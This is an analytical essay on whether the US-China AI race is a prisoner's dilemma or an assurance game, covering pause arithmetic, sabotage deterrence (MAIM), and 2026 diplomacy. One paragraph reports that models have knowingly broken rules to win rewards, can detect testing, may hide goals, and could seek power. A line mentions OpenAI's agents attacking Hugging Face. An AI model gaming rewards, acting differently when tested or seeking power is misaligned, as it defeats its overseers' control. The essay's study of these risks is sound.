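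Followers have recently stayed close to the leader. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap between American and Chinese models was 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

China appears further behind when the gap is measured in months rather than test scores. An opinion article in The Washington Times cited a gap of three to six months in June, and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. Both measures can be right, because when models approach the maximum score on a test, the difference between their scores shrinks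 even if one reached that level much earlier. Public tests also leave out models that companies have not released.

Developers that are behind catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that Chinese developers have world-class talent but too little computing power, and have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in American export controls. It thinks closing off both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weakening these competitors, but the difference in resources is real. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

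China's advantage is that it has many strong AI developers, so a setback at one matters little. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts China's dozens of strong companies with three American frontier companies.

Rhodium Group projects how far the computing gap could change. The table shows American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad:

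| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American computing power through approved companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and remote access | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The American lead therefore depends partly on policy. Strict controls would make it safer for the United States to slow down, since China would take longer to catch up. They would also make racing more attractive to the United States and give China more reason to believe that an agreement would keep it behind.

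### What a state keeps if it stops alone

A state that forgoes nuclear weapons may still have an ally's protection, conventional forces and years of warning, which limit how much it loses if its rival does not show the same restraint. The United States and China have no stronger ally, but if either stopped developing AI, it would keep its nuclear weapons, armed forces, chips, researchers and every model it had already trained. Unless AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, the state that pauses is much better protected than a non-nuclear state facing a nuclear rival.

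A state that pauses is least protected in cyberspace. A rival with a better model could find flaws in the paused state's software before the defenders did and exploit them within days. The paused state might therefore lose little in the first months and a great deal soon afterwards, with less warning than a nuclear programme would give.

How long it can afford to wait depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured at the normal pace of progress. If it slows to a fraction s of that pace while its rival moves at a fraction v, the lead lasts

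L / (v − s) months.

With a lead of six months, this gives:

| | Rival continues at full speed | Rival slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses completely** | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Leader slows to half speed** | 12 months | The lead does not shrink |

If the leader slowed down, a rival that had been copying it might slow too, even without an agreement. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for the United States to start with domestic limits, since the American models available for Chinese companies to learn from would then be less capable. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying, so the half-speed figure is only an illustration. If China, which is already behind, paused alone, it would not get this benefit and would fall further behind from the first day.

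Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States can accept slower research because its computing power matters more than its lead of a few months. He estimates that the United States has about nine units of computing power for every one of China's. If China used half of its unit for research, an American company could match that effort with 0.5 units, leaving the United States 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. The United States could then run far more AI systems in its economy and defence, even if Chinese models were equally good.

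That argument supports slowing research while continuing to deploy AI, and Parrack does not extend it to a complete pause. The argument also assumes that more copies of a model can make up for lower quality, but nine copies of a model that cannot find a flaw in a network may be no better at defending it than one. Under Rhodium Group's projections, a nine-to-one advantage could also shrink considerably by 2030.

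Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the ordinary safety rules advocates actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. It points out that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one.

### Whether the United States should pause first

Opponents of unilateral restraint usually begin with how small the American lead is. The Washington Times article argues that when China is only months behind, any American hesitation gives it a strategic advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) adds that China gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. The institute expects courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies do not. In the game's terms, the United States would get S and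 China would get T.

In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a September 2026 commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Hal Brands argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, but must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society rejects the usual assumption that China would keep racing even if the United States slowed down, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

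Dario Amodei wants a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could make it safely.

In the AI Futures Project's reply of 1 December 2026, Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while looking for ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead is far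 shorter than that, so domestic restraint alone cannot be enough.

The values used earlier for the RAND model illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and the danger from racing subtracts 2. Suppose that a pause lowers the American chance of coming first by 10 percentage points, and that no deal is possible without it. The pause lowers the expected payoff by 0.1 × 6, or 0.6, and a deal would raise it by 2 by removing the danger. Pausing first is then worthwhile if it has more than a 30% chance of producing a deal. If the pause lowers the chance of coming first by 20 points, or if coming first is worth 16, the chance of a deal has to exceed 60%.

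Amodei thinks the danger is smaller than Lifland does, because he expects developers to learn to make AI safe while continuing at a slower pace. The smaller the danger, the more likely a deal must be to justify pausing. So the two could agree entirely about China and still disagree about pausing.

The value of the signal is uncertain. The leader would give up little by pausing briefly, particularly if it kept accumulating chips, so Beijing might reasonably see the pause as a rest. A longer pause would be more convincing, but it would bring China closer to parity. That might also make an agreement more acceptable to Beijing, if Salib is right that China will not accept permanent second place. In either case, China would need to be able to confirm that American companies had stopped.

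### Whether a rival can cancel the gain

A state has less reason to race if its rival can later take away what it won. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a simple nuclear game. Building a bomb costs 1, and a state that builds one before its rival can take 2 from it. If both build, neither can take anything. The payoffs are T = 1 for building alone, R = 0 if neither builds, P = −1 if both build and S = −2 if only the rival builds, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival soon builds its own bomb, the first builder ends up with about −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have had if neither had built.

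The second country to build nuclear weapons can cancel the first country's advantage with a smaller arsenal, because a few surviving weapons are enough to destroy cities. A weaker second AI might not offer the same protection, because it may be unable to stop the first AI from breaking into the second country's networks or improving faster. The second country would then have to rely on its nuclear weapons or act before the leader finished developing its AI.

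Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on the second possibility. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that tries to dominate through superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it keeps control of the system. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project, first by covertly interfering with training and then, if necessary, by physically attacking data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to dominate this way.

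Sabotage changes the game by lowering T and raising S. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and suppose that successful sabotage brings both states back to P. Ignoring the costs of the sabotage itself, the results are:

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | T | S | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4 | 0.4 | None is enough |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 22% |

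Reliable sabotage could therefore create an assurance game. Like Salib's proposal, it would do so through threats, and the states would still need a way to see who was racing.

Researchers at RAND doubt that the threat behind MAIM is credible. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) first set out their criticism, and Mazarr has since developed it. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence quickly might also block the attack. Mazarr fears that each side would grow increasingly paranoid about the other and strike by mistake. He adds that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on neither side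 being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

A threat of sabotage is easier to believe if losing the race would be ruinous. Suppose sabotage succeeds but has a probability w of starting a major war, with a payoff of −20. The saboteur's expected payoff is 2(1 − w) − 20w, compared with S if it does nothing. Sabotage therefore makes sense only if the risk of war is below 9% when S is 0, or below 36% when S is −6. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the loser's survival to be at stake, while Mazarr expects slow and uneven progress, so their views of MAIM follow from their views of the first-mover advantage.

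In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. Covert sabotage also avoids some of RAND's objections, since it need not hit hundreds of sites. But it may only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

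MAIM depends on states threatening sabotage but rarely carrying it out. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that these threats do not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Root's model, published in June 2026, does reach an equilibrium, but in it both states sabotage each other, even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth.

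For example, suppose with invented payoffs that each state gets 4 if neither sabotages the other, and that sabotage adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and takes 3 from the victim's. A lone saboteur gets 5 and its victim gets 1. If both attack, each gets 2. With these payoffs, the ability to sabotage is a source of the prisoner's dilemma that Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will solve.

The difference is that under MAIM, a state that holds back is safe from attack, so it has a reason to hold back. If rivals attack regardless, restraint doesn't protect it. Root finds that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition even more unstable. For MAIM to work, states would therefore have to agree on which projects are too dangerous and leave the others alone, which brings back the problem of defining a threshold.

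Mazarr instead proposes that both governments make their societies harder to harm and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They think that expecting an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race.

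Neither proposal includes a slowdown, but if states could survive coming second, S would rise and T would fall, and an agreement to slow down would need less trust. Mazarr's suggestion to hide and disperse parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack could work against such an agreement, because it would also make it harder for inspectors to find a country's chips.

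## The argument that shared danger makes AI an assurance game

A nuclear weapon that works as designed threatens the enemy, but an AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm everyone, including the state that built it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, calls this a "public cost". This cost lowers the payoffs from both racing alone (T) and mutual racing (P). If it pushes T below the payoff from mutual restraint (R), the states are in an assurance game, and the main obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust.

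### The first model of a dangerous race

The models behind this argument derive from a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. That team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

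The winner of a safe race gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster gives everyone 0. If the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster in equilibrium is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

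More information usually makes the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because when the race is close both teams will cut corners, one to overtake and the other to stay ahead. Inspections could therefore do harm if they reveal how far each side has got, even if checking only whether each side has stopped would help.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Later writers dropped this assumption, and most of the case for an assurance game comes from dropping it.

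### Why the winner should fear the race

*The Manhattan Trap* argues from its opponents' premises. Anyone who wants the United States to race must believe that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs and argue that they imply a serious risk of war, loss of control and concentrated power.

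War could come before the race ends, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project while it still can. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not have this reason, but it would not be racing either. The leader could try to work in secret, though the size of the project makes that difficult. A rival that thought it was winning would have less reason to attack, but then the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Good security would keep the rival from stealing the model and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

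A decisive advantage would also make loss of control worse, because a system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman think it would make loss of control more likely as well. To get that far ahead of every rival, the AI would have to improve extremely fast, and methods that controlled one generation might fail on a far more capable one a few months later.

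Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how developers might lose control. Developers reward a model for behaving as they want, but they mostly do not know why it behaves that way. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so the model may act differently once it is in use. Models have already knowingly broken rules to obtain a reward, and they can often detect when they are being tested. A superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile, because more power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal.

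Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need capable models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing models for danger, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it.

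The third danger is domestic. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman address this argument to Americans who want to race in defence of democracy. It is less persuasive to a leader who expects to be one of the few in charge, and the prospect of that power may even raise the leader's T.

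### The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman print these payoffs for what they call a trust dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists normally put the row player's payoff first. Read that way, a state gets 10 or 2 from cooperating and 0 or 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate whatever its rival does. But the text says that if one state defects, the other should defect as well. The table agrees with the text only if the column player's payoff comes first. Then T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0, and the required trust is

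(1 − 0) / ((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)) = 1/9, or about 11%.

Very imperfect inspections would then be enough. However, a race with these payoffs would be extraordinarily dangerous. If 0 is the worst outcome and 10 the best, a payoff of 2 is as good as an 80% chance of the worst outcome and a 20% chance of the best, and a payoff of 1 is as good as a 90% chance of the worst and a 10% chance of the best.

The same paper gives an example in which racing is still rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and the American government considers these outcomes equally bad. It therefore decides to build superintelligence, although it knows this endangers humanity.

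The American government in this example would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%, so its required trust is 90%, about eight times the table's figure. A government that was 60% sure of China's restraint would need inspectors with at least an 83% chance of finding a secret project, whereas with the table's payoffs it would need no inspectors. If it also counted the risks of war and a coup, and put the total risk from building at 40%, its required trust would fall to 60%.

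Both sets of payoffs produce an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman are right that even a mild preference for mutual restraint is enough to create one, but if the preference is only mild, each side needs very high trust that the other will hold back before it chooses restraint itself.

### How likely and how bad a disaster must be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple formula for when the game changes. Winning safely is worth W, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −W, a disaster is worth −D and a world in which nobody builds is worth 0. If the winner loses control with probability q, a state that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than mutual restraint when

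q > W / (W + D).

The risk has to exceed 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but if superintelligence is dangerous, building it is the same act as using it. A state that had held back could not retaliate, so Ash thought restraint made sense only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The essay answers that the harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula.

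That harm does affect the required trust. When losing is as bad as winning is good, the required trust is (1 − q)W/(qD). With D nine times W, it is 100% at a 10% risk, so restraint at the threshold requires certainty. At a 20% risk it is 44%, or 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. The fear that Ash describes therefore cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual restraint much harder to reach.

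Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time:

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| The winner may not get a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation reduces the danger further | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

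They intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes. Even so, the assurance game appears only in the last row, where R rises because states that cooperate could work together on safety and would be less likely to fight. In the second row, they lower P because racing is dangerous but leave T unchanged, although a state that races alone is also in danger. If they had also lowered T by 1 in that row, the third row would already be an assurance game, with a required trust of 50%.

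Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. Katja Grace made a related point in TIME in 2023, warning that talk of an arms race makes researchers and investors more convinced that they must pursue their own interests, which may differ from society's.

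### Four outcomes in one model

Roussel and colleagues combine the danger and the first-mover advantage in a single model. Each state either races to superintelligence or pauses to make its development as safe as possible. A state that comes first has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. If the winner keeps control, coming first is worth 1 and coming second is worth 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states receive −L. W ranges from 0, when coming first brings no advantage, to 1, when the winner takes everything.

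Another parameter, σ, stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, a slight advantage in capability or speed usually decides the race. For two equal states and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of coming first from 50% to 82%. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

T = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15L)

R = 0.5

P = 0.425 − 0.15L

S = 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15L.

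| L | T | R | P | S | Result | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race | None is enough |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Depends on trust | 79% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Depends on trust | 20% |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause | 0% |

Both states race if L is below about 1.6, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states play an assurance game, called Trust. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses even if the other races. Pausing alone helps in this model because the state that pauses still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and would build it safely.

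A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes restraint easier:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if L is below | Both pause if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the remaining outcome, Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens only when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. By racing while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Subversion then occurs if L is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and above 3.6 both pause. If the two governments agree about how bad a disaster would be, it therefore takes the prospect of a worse disaster to make the laggard pause than to make the frontrunner pause.

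### What a pause would give up

Neither Katzke and Futerman nor Roussel and colleagues count the commercial returns a state would give up by pausing. Suppose these returns are worth 0.1, a tenth of the value of a safe win, whatever the state's rival does. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both now race unless L exceeds 2.4, and a state pauses against a racing rival only if L exceeds 12.5.

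Fudenberg and Koh do count profits in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and they still find that enough danger produces restraint. Suppose two equally advanced firms would increase their profits by 10% a year at full speed, safety research moves half as fast, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant once the firms are ahead of safety research. Keeping to the pace of safety research then reduces their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so they prefer it to mutual racing only if racing brings at least a 5% annual risk of disaster. The only harm these firms consider is the loss of their own future profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would accept the slower pace at a lower risk.

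Commercial returns therefore mean that the danger must be greater for restraint to make sense, but they do not defeat the argument. A more serious problem is that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, the states give up nothing by pausing together. After the pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, now without risk, and each is as likely to be first as if both had raced. The model therefore fits a temporary pause that is certain to solve the control problem but, like the RAND model, not a long ban.

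The results change if mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, and if a state that stops alone always loses the race. Suppose a government values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. Both states then race unless L exceeds 2.3, up from 1.6. If L is 5, the required trust is 52% instead of 20%. If the government values that world at only 0.2, the threshold for L rises to 4.3. Safe Harmony disappears, because a state that stops alone no longer has a chance of replacing a dangerous system with a safe one.

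Leaders may also have personal reasons to dislike a ban. A reader's comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that someone in power might see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death. For that person a long ban could be nearly as bad as a disaster.

### If AI advances gradually

The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* depends on a sudden leap in capability. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improved gradually, other states could follow closely behind, and the leader would probably never gain a decisive advantage. But that advantage is also their reason to expect preventive war, a system stronger than any army, and development too fast to control, so without it much of the danger would disappear.

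Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same doubt. They suggest that an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, while an AI only one level ahead might not. A less valuable victory lowers T in their table, which brings the states closer to an assurance game.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much the danger falls along with the prize. In the earlier example from the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the required trust stays at 60% if gradual progress halves both the gain from accelerating and the added danger. But commercial returns need not shrink when the military prize does. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the extra return per round that would end the assurance game falls from about 0.09 to 0.04. Gradual progress would therefore make the race less frightening, but it could also leave the states with too little shared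 fear to outweigh ordinary economic competition.

Governments might also make different assumptions about the rewards. A leader can believe that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and still expect it to obey. Katzke and Futerman show that losing control of such a system would be disastrous, and they give reasons to think a race makes this more likely, but they take no position on how likely it is, and whether governments face an assurance game depends on that probability.

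### What experts believe about the risk

The broadest evidence is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary, 40% of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

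These figures are out of date. In 2023 the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect that within a decade. More recent estimates are mostly individual judgments and range widely. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". The AI Futures Project, whose estimate Gan used to model pauses, put it at 75% if development continues at full speed. Some of the spread reflects differences in what they counted as a catastrophe and what pace they assumed.

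Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys from 2023 and earlier. But respondents estimated the overall chance of a disaster, and the model's input should be the risk that racing adds compared with pausing. If that risk were only 5%, under their formula both states would race unless L exceeded 2.9, and both would pause if it exceeded 5.2. The 5.2 threshold is lower than before because, in the model, a state that takes fewer risks also gains less speed by racing.

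L is even harder to estimate, because surveys can't measure how much worse extinction is than defeat. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the two are equally bad, which would reasonably describe a government that cares only about its own survival. A government that also cares about its people would think extinction much worse, since most of them would survive a defeat.

The game depends on what governments believe. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points to open letters, polls and new safety institutes as evidence that people see a growing danger, but it concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk. Concern among researchers and voters is weak evidence of a president's private estimate of L, particularly since most of the letters and polls are Western. Two of the underlying model's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a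 ban on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Those who do would have little reason to start a preventive war over it, but they would also underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Restraint is least likely from a leader who believes superintelligence would bring great benefits but doesn't believe it is dangerous.

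Each government must also believe that the other is afraid. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that would both prefer to stop, but each suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never will. If trust is low enough, both keep going and disaster is certain. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and if trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

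## What the United States and China have said and done

Outsiders have to infer how Washington and Beijing rank mutual restraint against winning alone, using what each government says and does. Much of this evidence is consistent with more than one game.

### What each game predicts

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offers** | Specific offers to slow down if the rival does | Agreement in words that leaves both free to race | Open refusal |
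| **Inspection** | Willing to inspect and be inspected | Keen to inspect, reluctant to be inspected | Little interest |
| **Pace before an agreement** | Races while trust is too low | Races | Races |
| **Pace once the rival has visibly slowed** | Slows | Races | Races |

Continued racing is weak evidence of whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because states in an assurance game also race until each trusts the other enough to slow down. A state's response to a rival that had visibly slowed would be much stronger evidence, but neither government has yet faced that choice. Willingness to accept inspectors is also ambiguous. A state in a prisoner's dilemma may want them if it expects to deal with its rival for a long time, since it cannot punish cheating that it does not see.

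Promises of restraint are weak evidence because a state that plans to race still gains if its rival holds back. In the first assurance game, a racing state gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so a state would promise restraint whether or not it planned to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990. Gary Charness tested it with laboratory players in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that messages sent before the players chose still helped them cooperate. Refusals can also mislead, because a government that would accept a mutual limit may reject one in public to get better terms or to avoid looking weak at home.

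Some conduct is still more informative than the rest. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the three games equally likely, and that governments in each game would act in these ways with the following (invented) probabilities:

| Conduct | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Observer's new belief in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to talks and a warning channel | 90% | 90% | 70% | 36% |
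| Offers mutual inspection of data centres | 40% | 10% | 1% | 78% |

Talks barely change the observer's initial estimate of 33%, because almost any government would agree to them. An offer of inspection would be much stronger evidence, because a government that intends to cheat would have more to lose by making one.

### The Washington summit

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks. The American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency.

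Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On 24 September Donald Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But at the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

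The White House gave the American account of the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026) explains its terms in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, so the dialogue's name does not mean that they were discussing limits on AI far beyond human ability.

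The announced terms included no limits on training or capability and no inspections. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a short statement with few details. In the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) found no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw more value in the working-level contacts, which he took as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

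An incident channel is useful in all three games. Even two racing states want to avoid a war that starts because one mistakes a runaway AI system for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but the number of Soviet warheads more than tripled before the 1972 arms limits.

The AI channel could build trust if either government used it to report something embarrassing that it could have hidden, such as one of its companies losing control of a model. But the White House did not say what counts as an incident. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an American company.

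### The November dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

By late October, officials were discussing whether the leaders' next meeting could produce cooperation on AI, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In November, more than six weeks after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were still establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

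The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua did not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue in its account of the meeting, and neither did Bessent in his reported remarks afterwards. If officials did hold the promised exchange, neither government announced any result from it alongside the leaders' meeting.

Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump later told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails, but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"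 for AI at Third Summit*).

Bessent described a more definite result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Biden and Xi's statement in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reported Xi's general remark about human control and no military pledge. It will be hard to hold China to an unwritten promise that only the United States has described in detail.

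This promise does not restrain AI development, because each government can still build the most capable system it can as long as a person approves any attack. Generals lose little by accepting that condition, particularly if they do not trust the system. The promise would also be very hard to check, since inspectors cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

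Bessent said competition would not affect the promise, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A prisoner's dilemma predicts that the two countries would agree in words and keep racing, but this behaviour also fits an assurance game with too little trust. Export controls fit either game, because they protect the leading country whether it is cautious or ambitious.

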